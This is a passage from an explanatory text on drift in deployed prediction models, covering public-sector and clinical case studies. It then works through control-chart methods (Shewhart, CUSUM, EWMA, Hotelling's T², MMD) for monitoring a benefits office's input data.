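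A model can also fail without a mismatch between its development data and the data it later meets. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether two common questionnaires could predict if children would return to their birth parents. Of the models that used only questionnaire scores, the most accurate was right 86.4% of the time but identified only 16.7% of the children who did not return. Picking a fifth of the cases at random would have found more of them. High accuracy was easy to reach because most children went home. The researchers trained and tested the model on records from the same agency and documented no change in the data, so this is a case of uninformative inputs and a misleading measure of success.

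### Pretrial risk scores after bail reform

In the United States, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and many courts give them a score that estimates each defendant's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again. In the 2018 law review article *Danger Ahead*, John Logan Koepke and David Robinson warned that developers had trained such tools on data from before bail reform. A court might since have stopped requiring money for release, or started texting people reminders of their court dates. The old data do not reflect the benefit of these changes, so the scores, which Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", may overstate the risk.

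Suppose that, of 100 defendants with a given age and criminal record, 20 used to miss a court date, and that reminders reduce this to 15. The tool still estimates their risk at 20%. A judge who detains everyone with an estimated risk above 18% will detain these defendants even though their real risk is below that limit. This is concept shift, so monitoring defendants' ages or criminal records might not reveal it.

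Reform can also change who is released before trial. A developer can learn whether someone misses court only if a judge releases that person. If judges begin to release people they would once have detained, the tool will score a group with few or no outcomes in its training data. A chart of everyone released might show this change, which would not appear in a chart of everyone arrested.

This is drift if the tool worked before the reform and overestimates risk afterwards. A court that adopts an old tool after its reform has instead chosen unsuitable data, much as Amsterdam did. Koepke and Robinson argue persuasively about the direction of the error, but they do not measure its size in any particular court.

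### Kidney injury at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Better measurements come from medicine, where hospitals eventually record the outcome for nearly every patient. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They developed the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which treat military veterans, and tested them on patients admitted over almost a decade afterward.

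*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' c-statistic, which is the same as ROC-AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, stayed at roughly 0.75 up to 2012, so the models kept ranking patients about as well as before. But kidney injuries fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

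If only the base rate had changed, the correction formula would turn a score of 0.20 into about 0.17. But the patients were also older on admission than before, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and they took more medication of various kinds. A chart of patients' ages could have detected this shift. The scores were now too high, but anyone who saw the alarm might reasonably have guessed that they were too low, on the assumption that an older population faced more kidney injuries.

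A more extreme example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Average predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the predicted risk rose, while deaths fell. The original study suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The model overstated the risk by a factor of about 1.4 at first and 2.7 by the end. The initial error came from a mismatch that already existed in 2001, and the increase came from drift.

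The Veterans Affairs study is the clearest example of drift among these cases because it followed the same models in the same hospital system as their calibration worsened. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, tried to identify the causes. As injuries became rarer, all the models overpredicted more. Where the models diverged from one another, the links between features and outcome had also changed. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than regression models, and Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks.

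That ranking doesn't hold everywhere. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical forecasting, describes a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression stayed better calibrated in later periods than tree-based models. Its calibration slope, which compares how extreme the predictions are with how extreme they should be, stayed close to the ideal value of 1. The tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were somewhat too extreme. An agency that picks a supposedly robust type of model still needs to monitor it.

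### What public-sector practitioners described

Published evaluations rarely show how the data came to change. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) is the best source on this. It reports interviews, held in late 2016, with 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for governments in five countries other than the United States. They worked in areas such as tax, policing, justice and child protection.

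A modeller in a regional police department was trying to predict where human trafficking would occur. The department had very few reports of trafficking until someone in its intelligence unit received a tip and began to look into car washes. Once the new reports entered the data, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes. Trafficking itself may not have changed, but the police had changed where they looked, which altered the recorded relation between type of business and trafficking. A chart of the model's input features would not have shown this change, because the city had the same car washes as before, but a count of trafficking reports by type of business would have shown it immediately.

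Another modeller, at a justice ministry, said that changes in sentencing brought "influxes of different sorts of people" into prison. This kind of change does appear in the inputs. If a new law sends more people to prison for short sentences, the distribution of sentence length shifts, and a chart can detect it. The ministry can also act before an alarm, because parliament publishes new laws before they take effect.

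Some models changed the data they later received. The police lead on a project in a large city said that sending officers to the places with the highest predicted crime displaced the crime, and that in the first four weeks of the trial "the probability of being correct just tanked". The team began updating the model every two or three weeks and adding data on where officers had been and what they did there. Performance recovered at the third update. This drift was partly a design problem, because the developers could have expected patrols to affect crime. Much research on changing data comes from online advertising, where such effects are weaker because, as Veale and colleagues point out, a single advert hardly changes anyone's behaviour.

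Other complaints had little to do with change over time. A tax official worried that a country with fewer resources was buying models its vendor had trained elsewhere and lacked the staff to adapt them, so the data would be mismatched from the first day. A police modeller found that one woman phoned whenever her child was out after 10 pm and called back half an hour later to say all was well. As a result, the model predicted that children always go missing at ten o'clock. The modeller removed her calls by hand, which corrected a fault in the data rather than a shift.

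These accounts come from people the researchers found through news reports, official documents and personal contacts, so they can't show how often such things happen. But they explain why an agency may not hear about a change from its own staff. A police officer who records an incident may not know that a model elsewhere in the organisation uses the record, and the modeller may not know that officers have started recording incidents differently. Veale and colleagues suggest better communication, and also consider detecting shifts automatically when communication fails. They regard such detection as difficult in theory and harder in practice, partly because someone who knows the work must decide which changes matter.

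### Why mistakes by public agencies are costly

When a model replaces the first screening, its mistakes can affect everyone who applies, while a caseworker who misjudges a certain kind of application affects only the applications that caseworker handles. The Pulitzer Center's story describes two earlier scandals involving automated fraud detection, in which the Dutch tax authorities' hunt for childcare benefit fraud led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents over six years, and the state of Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The story does not attribute either failure to a change in the data, so these cases are not evidence about drift, but drift in a system of that size could harm as many people.

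A wrong flag does damage before anyone makes a final decision. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Meanwhile, a payment someone needs for rent may arrive late. An investigation after the city has paid can force people to return the money and push some of them into debt. Staff checked each flagged application before a full investigation, though human review has limits.

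Appeals are a slow way to discover that a model is making errors. Someone under investigation may not yet have a decision to appeal, and may never learn that a score prompted the investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, such systems generally give people few ways to challenge or even understand what has happened to them.

A private company that treats customers badly can expect some of them to leave. Welfare applicants have to use the authority responsible for where they live, and defendants can't choose a court with a better risk-scoring model. Because they can't go elsewhere, the agency won't see a drop in cases that would reveal its model is performing badly.

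## Setting up control charts for individual features

A benefits office has to look for drift in the applications themselves, because it can't rely on appeals or lost customers to reveal it. The office can calculate a control chart in a spreadsheet, but it first has to make several decisions about its data. These decisions can matter as much as the type of chart.

### Choosing the reference data

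A chart needs a centre line and limits. The office could calculate them from the held-back applications the developers used to validate the model, or from a stable period of live applications after launch.

When the reference is the validation data, an alarm means that applicants now differ from the people for whom the office has evidence that the model works. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that used a similar reference for models that forecast retail sales. The system stored a summary of each model's training data and compared new data with it every day.

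Data from before launch may differ from routine data for reasons other than drift. At a hospital in Eindhoven, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, charted how much staff corrected the organ outlines that a model had drawn on scans. Staff had tended to correct more during tests before launch, probably because they took extra care, so the researchers calculated their control limits from live use.

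Validation data may also lack dates. The office could then work out that individual incomes have a standard deviation of 400 euros, but not how much the daily mean varies. The mean of 200 independent incomes has a standard error of 400/√200, or 28.3 euros. The real figure will be higher if people who apply on the same day have similar incomes, perhaps because a factory has just laid off 30 of them. With live data, the office can measure directly how much the daily mean varies.

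A sensible compromise is to compare the two sources once and then take the limits from live data. Suppose 3,000 validation applications have a mean income of 1,400 euros, and the 12,000 applications from the first 60 working days have a mean of 1,460. The standard error of the difference is

400 × √(1/3,000 + 1/12,000) ≈ 8.2 euros,

so the gap is more than seven standard errors and almost certainly not chance. The office should find out whether the model works for the new applicants before it adopts 1,460 as the centre line. The rest of the example assumes that the two sources agree on 1,400.

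The reference can also move. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tests drift detection by comparing some data with a fixed set from before any drift and other data with the period just before. A moving reference can miss slow changes. Suppose average income falls by one euro every working day. Each week's mean is then five euros below the previous week's, but the standard error of that difference is about 18 euros, so a weekly comparison would almost never raise an alarm. After 100 working days the average has fallen by 100 euros, and a chart with a fixed reference would have shown the decline long before then.

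A short reference period gives unreliable limits. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* traces the usual advice, 25 samples of four or five measurements each, to the NIST handbook. In its simulations, estimates of the standard deviation from so little data were more than 10% too low about one time in ten. Limits that are 10% too narrow produce a false alarm every 144 points on average instead of every 370.

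An error in the centre line also causes false alarms, especially on the CUSUM chart described below, which adds up small deviations. With 16 reference days, the estimated mean will typically be off by a quarter of a daily standard error, which cuts the average time between false alarms from 465 days to about 140. With 100 reference days, the typical error is a tenth of a standard error and the average time is about 350 days. Van Acht and colleagues set limits for any organ with more than ten measurements, although they cite a recommendation of 300 for charts of individual values. An office with 200 applicants a day has less reason to start early, and 100 working days seems a reasonable minimum.

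An office that can't wait so long can widen its limits. The textbook describes a method by Gandy and Kvaløy, which repeatedly resamples the reference data to find limits that achieve the desired false-alarm rate with 90% probability. In an example with 100 reference observations, the method widened the limits by about 15%. Gandy and Kvaløy found that the wider limits delayed detection of real shifts only slightly.

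*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) adds that limits should be estimated from data that weren't used to fit the model. This advice applies to charts of quantities that depend on the fitted model. Those quantities vary less on the training cases than on new ones, so limits estimated from the training cases would be too narrow. Mean income doesn't depend on the model, so the office could use training applications for an income chart without this bias.

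### Raw inputs or the values the model receives

A program usually converts the data from the web form before it reaches the model. It might turn household types into numbers, divide yearly amounts by 12 and fill in blanks. The office can chart the entries before or after this step, but either choice misses some faults.

Suppose the form asks for yearly income and an update accidentally removes the division by 12. The raw entries look normal, but the model receives 16,800 instead of 1,400. Only a chart of the values the model receives would show the fault. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) describe Amazon's commercial monitoring service in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*. They list changes of unit or scale among the common events in industry that disrupt deployed models, and note that such faults often go unnoticed.

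Suppose that a fifth of applicants start leaving income blank and the program fills each blank with the average, 1,400. The mean of the values the model receives doesn't change, and their standard deviation falls only from 400 to about 358, but the number of blanks in the raw data jumps to 40 a day.

The office should chart the converted values, because those determine the scores, and count blanks and unknown codes in the raw data. Getting both may require some extra programming. Amazon's service at first analysed data as customers sent them, but many customers sent compressed data or data that still needed conversion. After Amazon let customers add their own processing steps, almost half came to rely on them.

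### Daily or weekly batches

A larger batch gives a more precise mean but takes longer to collect. With 1,000 applications a week, the standard error of the weekly mean is 12.6 euros, and limits three standard errors either side of 1,400 run from 1,362 to 1,438. A lasting rise of 28 euros equals one standard error of the daily mean, but 2.2 standard errors of the weekly mean. A weekly chart would detect this rise after 4.5 weeks on average, or about 22 working days, while a daily chart with three-standard-error limits would take 44. The weekly chart would raise a false alarm only about once in seven years.

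However, if a fault tripled every income on a Monday, the weekly chart would not show it until Friday evening, after the office had scored 1,000 people. Charts that carry information from day to day get most of the benefit of larger batches without this delay, so daily batches are the better default here. Weekly batches are better for an office that has ten applicants a day or whose Mondays always differ from its Fridays.

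The limits also have to reflect each batch's size. On a day with 120 applicants, the standard error is 36.5 euros, and the limits widen to 1,290 and 1,510. The simplest approach is to divide each day's deviation from 1,400 by that day's standard error and plot the result.

### Separate charts by region

Suppose the 200 applications come from four regions with 50 each, and average income falls by 100 euros in one of them. The overall mean falls by 25 euros, or 0.9 standard errors. In the affected region, the standard error is 56.6 euros, so the 100-euro fall is 1.8 standard errors. A CUSUM chart would take about 13 days to detect the change in the overall mean, but four or five days to detect it in the region's mean. If income rose by 100 euros in another region at the same time, the overall mean would not change.

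Regions that normally differ need their own centre lines, and small regions need more time. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) built CUSUM charts for a single hospital and a single quality measure at a time. They warn that a fair evaluation has to account for the number of cases and the normal failure rate, because both affect the results. Each extra chart also adds false alarms. An office of this size can probably manage four regional charts and an overall one, but it may not be able to manage forty local ones.

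The office can make these charts without keeping every application. For each region and day, it can store the number of applications, the sum of the incomes and the sum of their squares. It can then add up each of these totals across any combination of regions and days to calculate the exact mean and standard deviation. Nigenda and colleagues use such running totals in Amazon's service, with approximate methods for medians, which can't be calculated from totals.

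Storing the totals also leaves the office with a record of its inputs if it has to delete the original data. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that monitored chest X-rays inside two National Health Service trusts in Britain. The system kept its underlying data for 30 days, and the researchers went back for the second trust's data too late, so they could report on inputs at only one trust.

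### A statistic for each kind of feature

The mean is a suitable statistic for income, but it makes no sense for household type and can't show that a field has gone blank. In the table below, n is the number of applications in a batch, σ is the standard deviation of individual values, and p is the normal share. The examples assume 200 applications a day.

| What to chart | Standard error | Example |
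|---|---|---|
| Mean of an amount | σ/√n | Income: 28.3 euros |
| Spread (standard deviation) of an amount | about σ/√(2n) | Income: 20 euros |
| Share of applicants in a category | √(p(1 − p)/n) | Single parents, normally 30%: 3.2 percentage points |
| Share of blank fields | √(p(1 − p)/n) | Income blank, normally 2%: 1.0 point |
| Share outside a chosen range | √(p(1 − p)/n) | Income under 1,000 euros, normally 16%: 2.6 points |

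A chart of the daily standard deviation can reveal changes that leave the mean the same, such as an increase in both very poor and relatively well-off applicants. If incomes are roughly normal, the chart's limits are 340 and 460 euros. Real incomes usually have a long upper tail, which makes the daily standard deviation vary more than it would under a normal distribution, so it is safer to base the limits on its measured variation over the reference days.

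The share outside a range is most useful when the office picks a range that matters for the model's accuracy. In the first section's example, the model made more mistakes about applicants with incomes under 1,000 euros. These applicants normally make up 16% of the total, so the upper limit is 23.8%. If their share doubled to 32%, the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day, even if rising incomes among other applicants kept the mean at 1,400 euros.

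The usual limits assume a symmetrical, normal distribution, but counts of rare events such as blank fields have a longer upper tail. Three standard errors above 2% is just under 5%, so the chart would raise an alarm at ten blanks out of 200. By the exact binomial calculation, ten or more blanks occur by chance on about one day in 134. Raising the threshold to 11 blanks reduces false alarms to about one day in 395.

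Some changes can be detected without statistics. If the form sends a household code that never occurs in the reference data, one instance is enough reason to investigate. Nigenda and colleagues describe a lender whose model used applicants' age, which every application in the training data included. When the lender made the question optional, a check for missing values alerted the staff who maintained the model.

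### Three charts for mean income

Write x for the mean income on a given day, 1,400 for the reference mean and 28.3 for the standard error.

The Shewhart chart plots x itself, with limits at

1,400 ± 3 × 28.3,

or 1,315 and 1,485 euros. It treats every day separately, so a week of slightly high means counts for nothing unless one of them crosses a limit.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average z that gives recent days more weight:

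z(today) = λx + (1 − λ) z(yesterday), starting from z = 1,400.

With λ = 0.2, today's mean gets a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. The limits on day t are

1,400 ± L × 28.3 × √( [λ/(2 − λ)] × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] ).

The last bracket soon approaches 1, so with L = 3 the limits settle at 1,372 and 1,428. These are much closer to the centre than the Shewhart limits because averaging removes most of the daily variation. On the first day the limits are narrower still, at 1,383 and 1,417. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* recommends using these early limits, which greatly improve detection just after the chart starts. According to the same notes, an EWMA chart is generally insensitive to whether the data are normally distributed.

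The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations. Let y = (x − 1,400)/28.3, which is the day's deviation in standard errors. The chart keeps one sum for rises and another for falls:

C⁺(today) = max[0, C⁺(yesterday) + y − k]

C⁻(today) = max[0, C⁻(yesterday) − y − k].

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. With k = 0.5, the rising sum grows only on days when mean income is more than 14 euros above 1,400. With h = 5, the excess beyond that daily allowance must add up to about 141 euros to raise an alarm.

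The best k is half the shift that the office most wants to detect, measured in standard errors. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that, among charts with the same false-alarm rate, this choice detects that shift with the shortest average delay. A smaller k is better for smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones. Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, tested thresholds of four and eight standard deviations in 48 runs each, with an artificial shift partway through. The higher threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it raised the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 periods and detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41.

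The next table shows all three charts on twelve invented days. Something raises the true mean by 28 euros from day 4 onwards.

| Day | Mean income (Shewhart) | EWMA | y | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,411 | 1,402 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1,375 | 1,397 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1,406 | 1,399 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1,437 | 1,406 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1,417 | 1,408 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1,454 | 1,418 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
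| 7 | 1,423 | 1,419 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1,442 | 1,423 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1,403 | 1,419 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,448 | 1,425 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 1,428 | 1,426 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 1,446 | 1,430 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

The EWMA and CUSUM charts both raise an alarm on day 12. The Shewhart chart does not, because the highest daily mean, 1,454, is still well below its upper control limit.

A CUSUM chart also helps with the investigation. The rising sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the change began on day 4, and staff can look up what else happened that day. The textbook chapter also gives a formula for estimating the new mean from the sum. Here it is

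1,400 + 28.3 × 0.5 + 28.3 × 6.0/9 ≈ 1,433,

where 9 is the number of days since the sum left zero. The true figure in this example is 1,428.

An office that prefers the simpler Shewhart chart could add a rule that raises an alarm after a run of points on the same side of the centre line. Van Acht and colleagues set the run at nine points, with a small tolerance. Their rule gave no alarms about the model's outlines of the upper arm bone before a software upgrade and four after it. In their daily work, staff had also noticed that the outlines had got worse. In the table above, a plain version of the rule would have raised an alarm on day 11. But adding it to a Shewhart chart cuts the average time between false alarms from 370 days to about 215.

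### Putting the form error through the charts

When the new web form tripled everyone's recorded income, the daily mean rose by 99 standard errors, so any of these charts would have raised an alarm on the first day.

A partial fault is harder to detect. Suppose only the version of the form for old mobile phones asks for quarterly income, and two of the 200 applicants each day use it. If both earn 1,400 euros a month, each entry is 2,800 euros too high, and the daily mean rises by 2 × 2,800/200 = 28 euros. This is about one standard error, the size of the shift in the table above, but each of these applicants gets a score of 0.97 instead of 0.12.

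The textbook chapter gives average run lengths for all three types of chart. The figures below count working days until an alarm. The chapter's EWMA chart uses L = 2.938 instead of 3, which makes its false-alarm rate match the CUSUM chart's.

| Lasting shift in standard errors | In euros | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 28 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
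| 2 | 57 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 85 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 141 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

With two wrong entries a day, the model would mis-score an average of about 88 people before a Shewhart chart raised an alarm, and about 21 before a CUSUM chart did. The CUSUM chart is faster even though it raises fewer false alarms.

These numbers of people are approximate because the run lengths assume that only the mean changes, but the wrong entries also increase the spread. With exactly two wrong entries every day, the standard error of the daily mean rises from 28.3 to 29.4 euros, which shortens the Shewhart chart's average wait to about 38 days. If the number varies at random around an average of two, the standard error rises to about 35 euros. The average wait then falls to about 17 days, or 34 people, because an occasional day with five or six wrong entries has a good chance of crossing the limit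 by itself. The CUSUM chart's average wait stays near ten days in both cases.

A chart of the spread does much better. If two of a day's 200 incomes are 4,200 euros, the standard deviation rises from 400 to nearly 490 euros, past the upper limit of 460. The office would probably get an alarm within the first few days, so it should chart the spread alongside the mean, even if it is mainly worried about a change in average income.

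### Checking single applications

The quickest way to find this fault is to check each application individually. An income of 4,200 euros is an obvious error on its own, because it is seven standard deviations above the reference mean. In a batch with 199 other incomes, it shifts the average by only half a standard error.

Suppose the office flags every income over 3,000 euros, which is four standard deviations above the mean. If incomes were normally distributed, a correct application would exceed this limit only about once in 158 working days. The check would flag an entry of 4,200, so the office would find the fault on the first day, before anyone acts on the score. The form could also prompt the applicant to confirm the amount before submitting it.

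The check is less reliable for people who earn less. A tripled income exceeds the 3,000-euro limit only if the real income is over 1,000 euros, as it is for about 84% of applicants. With two wrong entries a day, at least one would therefore exceed the limit on about 97% of days, which is enough to reveal that the form is faulty. But someone who earns 900 euros a month would appear to earn 2,700 and pass the check, while their score rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Once the fault is known, the office has to find everyone who used the faulty form, including those whose incomes passed the check.

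Lowering the limit to 2,600 euros would flag 91% of the wrong entries, but also a correct application about every four days. Since real incomes are rarely normally distributed, the office should count how many reference applications exceed a proposed limit instead of relying on standard deviations. Van Acht and colleagues similarly set limits at the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles for measurements that were not normally distributed. At the office, those limits would be too narrow, flagging about nine ordinary applications a day. The office would need a limit closer to the 99.99th percentile, or one based on what a benefits applicant could plausibly earn.

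The test in the British hospitals gives some evidence that single-case checks find problems staff can fix. Luis and colleagues report that the system flagged a small proportion of X-rays as unusual, mostly because of correctable problems with image quality.

### Matching the chart to the shift

Checking applications one at a time can't detect sustained drift in which each one looks ordinary. For hospital models, Feng and colleagues suggest Shewhart charts and other outlier methods for isolated errors, and CUSUM or EWMA charts for a shift in the mean of a single input. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, mostly from the US Food and Drug Administration, took a similar approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They used three-standard-deviation limits to flag individual medical images and a CUSUM chart to follow the daily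 average.

The run lengths for daily means show that CUSUM and EWMA charts detect lasting shifts of up to about two standard errors, or 57 euros, much faster than the Shewhart chart. For shifts of about three standard errors or more, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, by less than a day on average.

The Shewhart chart has a clearer advantage with brief faults. Suppose a fault raises mean income by four standard errors for one day. The Shewhart chart has an 84% chance of raising an alarm that day. A CUSUM chart that starts from zero adds only about 3.5 to its sum, which is below the threshold of 5, and the sum then drifts back down. The 200 applicants from that day may still have wrong scores.

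The textbook chapter notes that many users run a Shewhart and a CUSUM chart together for this reason. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.4 is a compromise for an office that wants only one chart. On average, it detects a shift of one standard error in 12.7 days and a shift of three in 1.95 days, and it gives a false alarm every 370 days. A CUSUM and an EWMA with λ = 0.2 perform similarly. Staff may find the EWMA easier to read because it is in euros, while the CUSUM shows more clearly when the change began.

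After repairing a fault, the office can make the CUSUM chart more sensitive for a while in case the repair has failed. Lucas and Crosier, whose method the textbook describes, restart both sums at h/2 instead of zero. If mean income is still one standard error too high, the average wait for an alarm falls from 10.4 days to 6.35. If the repair has worked, the sums usually drop back towards zero, and the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430.

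## Monitoring many features, images and text together

Each chart so far follows a single feature, so it can miss a change in how features are related. Suppose the benefits office also records monthly rent. In the reference data, rent has a mean of 600 euros and a standard deviation of 100 euros. Its correlation with income is 0.8, because applicants who earn more usually pay more rent. With 200 applications a day, the standard error is 28.3 euros for mean income and 7.1 euros for mean rent.

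The office then rewords its form, and people who share a home start declaring the whole household's income but only their own share of the rent. One day, mean income is 1,457 euros and mean rent is 586 euros. Income is two standard errors above its reference mean and rent is two below, so neither Shewhart chart raises an alarm. But when mean income is high, mean rent is normally high too, so this combination would almost never occur by chance. JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, a statistics software guide, gives the example of a tall woman with small feet, whose height and foot size can each be within the normal range even though the combination is unusual.

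### Mahalanobis distance and Hotelling's T²

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a case is from the centre of the reference data, allowing for how the features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of values for the case and μ is the list of reference means. S is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference data hardly vary.

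Hotelling's T² applies the same idea to the means of n cases:

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ).

For two features this simplifies to

T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²),

where a and b are the deviations in standard errors and r is the correlation. On the day in the example, a = 2 and b = −2, so

T² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40.

If both means had been two standard errors high, T² would have been 4.4. With two features and normally distributed means, T² exceeds 11.8 on 0.27% of days, which is the false-alarm rate of a Shewhart chart. A limit of 11.8 would therefore flag the first day but not the second.

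A T² chart of daily means can still miss a change in the relation between features. Suppose a software fault attaches each applicant's rent to someone else's application from the same day. The daily means don't change, so T² doesn't either. To detect this fault, the office can calculate D² for every application and chart the daily average. This average is normally 2, the number of features, with a standard error of about 0.14. When the fault removes the correlation, the average rises to about 5.6.

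The average of D² is much less sensitive to shifts in the means. The reworded form would raise it by only 0.2, or 1.4 standard errors, so the office needs both charts.

### The multivariate EWMA chart

A T² chart treats each day separately, as a Shewhart chart does. The multivariate EWMA chart first calculates an ordinary EWMA, z, of each feature's deviation in standard errors, starting from zero. It then plots T² for these averages, using a covariance matrix multiplied by λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] on day t, because the averages vary less than single days' values. *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which uses the chart to look for structural damage, notes that analysts usually choose λ between 0.1 and 0.3 to detect small shifts. With λ = 1, the chart is the same as Hotelling's T² chart.

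Suppose the reworded form has a weaker effect, raising mean income by 0.6 standard errors (17 euros) and lowering mean rent by 0.6 (4 euros). The table uses λ = 0.2 and leaves out random variation.

| Day | z for income | z for rent | T² for the day alone | Multivariate EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 3.6 | 10.5 |
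| 4 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 3.6 | 13.6 |

With the limit at 11.8, the multivariate EWMA chart raises an alarm on day 4. A CUSUM chart of one feature takes 38 days on average to detect a shift of half a standard error.

The multivariate chart is faster because the combined shift is equivalent to 1.9 standard errors, the square root of 3.6. Lowry and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, showed that for normally distributed data the chart's average run length depends on the shift only through this combined distance. They recommend running a T² chart alongside it, because if the average z is positive when a downward shift begins, it has to return to zero before it can move towards the opposite limit, which delays the alarm.

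### Finding the features behind an alarm

Staff can see from a T² of 40 that something is wrong, but not what it is. They can recalculate T² with each feature left out in turn and see how far it falls. Suppose the office also tracks household size, which is half a standard error high and unrelated to the other two features. T² is then 40.25. Leaving out household size lowers it only to 40, but leaving out either income or rent lowers it to 4.25. The problem therefore involves income and rent together.

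For a mean income of 1,457 euros, the reference data predict a mean rent of 611 euros, with a standard error of 4.2 euros. The actual mean rent is 586 euros, six standard errors lower. The calculation treats rent and income the same way, so it can't show whether people are understating their rent or overstating their income, and someone has to read a few applications to find out.

### Too many features and too few cases

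A covariance matrix for p features has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, which is three for two features and 1,275 for 50. If the office estimates the matrix from 50 or fewer daily means, some combination of the 50 features will not have varied at all in the reference data. The matrix then has no inverse, so T² is undefined.

A few more days make it possible to calculate T², but the result is misleading. With 100 reference days and 50 features, the estimated inverse of the matrix is about twice as large as it should be, so T² averages about 104 on ordinary days instead of 50. This is above the limit of about 82, so the chart would raise false alarms on most days. The office can largely avoid this by estimating the matrix from the 20,000 individual applications received on those days, provided that people who apply on the same day are no more alike than people who apply on different days.

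Another solution is to ignore the correlations and keep only the variances. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* does this to make a similar chart practical for neural networks. In the rent example, however, T² would fall from 40 to 8, and the chart would miss the problem.

Principal component analysis replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations that account for most of the variation. For income and rent, the first combination is the sum of the two deviations and accounts for 90% of the variation. An office that kept only this combination would add +2 and −2 and get zero. Combinations that account for little variation sometimes reveal a fault.

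Adding features to a combined chart can also hide a large change in one of them. With 15 unrelated features, the limit for T² is about 35. If one feature rises by four standard errors, T² averages 31, so the combined chart misses the change on about two days in three. The feature's own Shewhart chart has an 84% chance of catching it each day. The office should therefore keep its single-feature charts and add combined charts for small groups of features that normally move together.

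### Comparing whole distributions

T² looks only at means and covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any kind of difference between two distributions, given enough data. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. With a common choice, two applicants with the same income score 1, two whose incomes differ by one standard deviation score 0.61, and two who differ by three score 0.01. Then

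MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

Suppose the mean income stays at 1,400 euros but the standard deviation of incomes doubles. If incomes are normally distributed, the average similarity is 0.577 between two old applications, 0.333 between two new ones and 0.408 between an old one and a new one. MMD² is therefore 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408 = 0.094. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

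To decide whether 0.094 is large, the office can mix the old and new applications, split them at random many times and recalculate MMD² for each split. The method needs more data and computation as the number of features grows, and the result depends on how quickly the kernel's similarity scores fall with distance.

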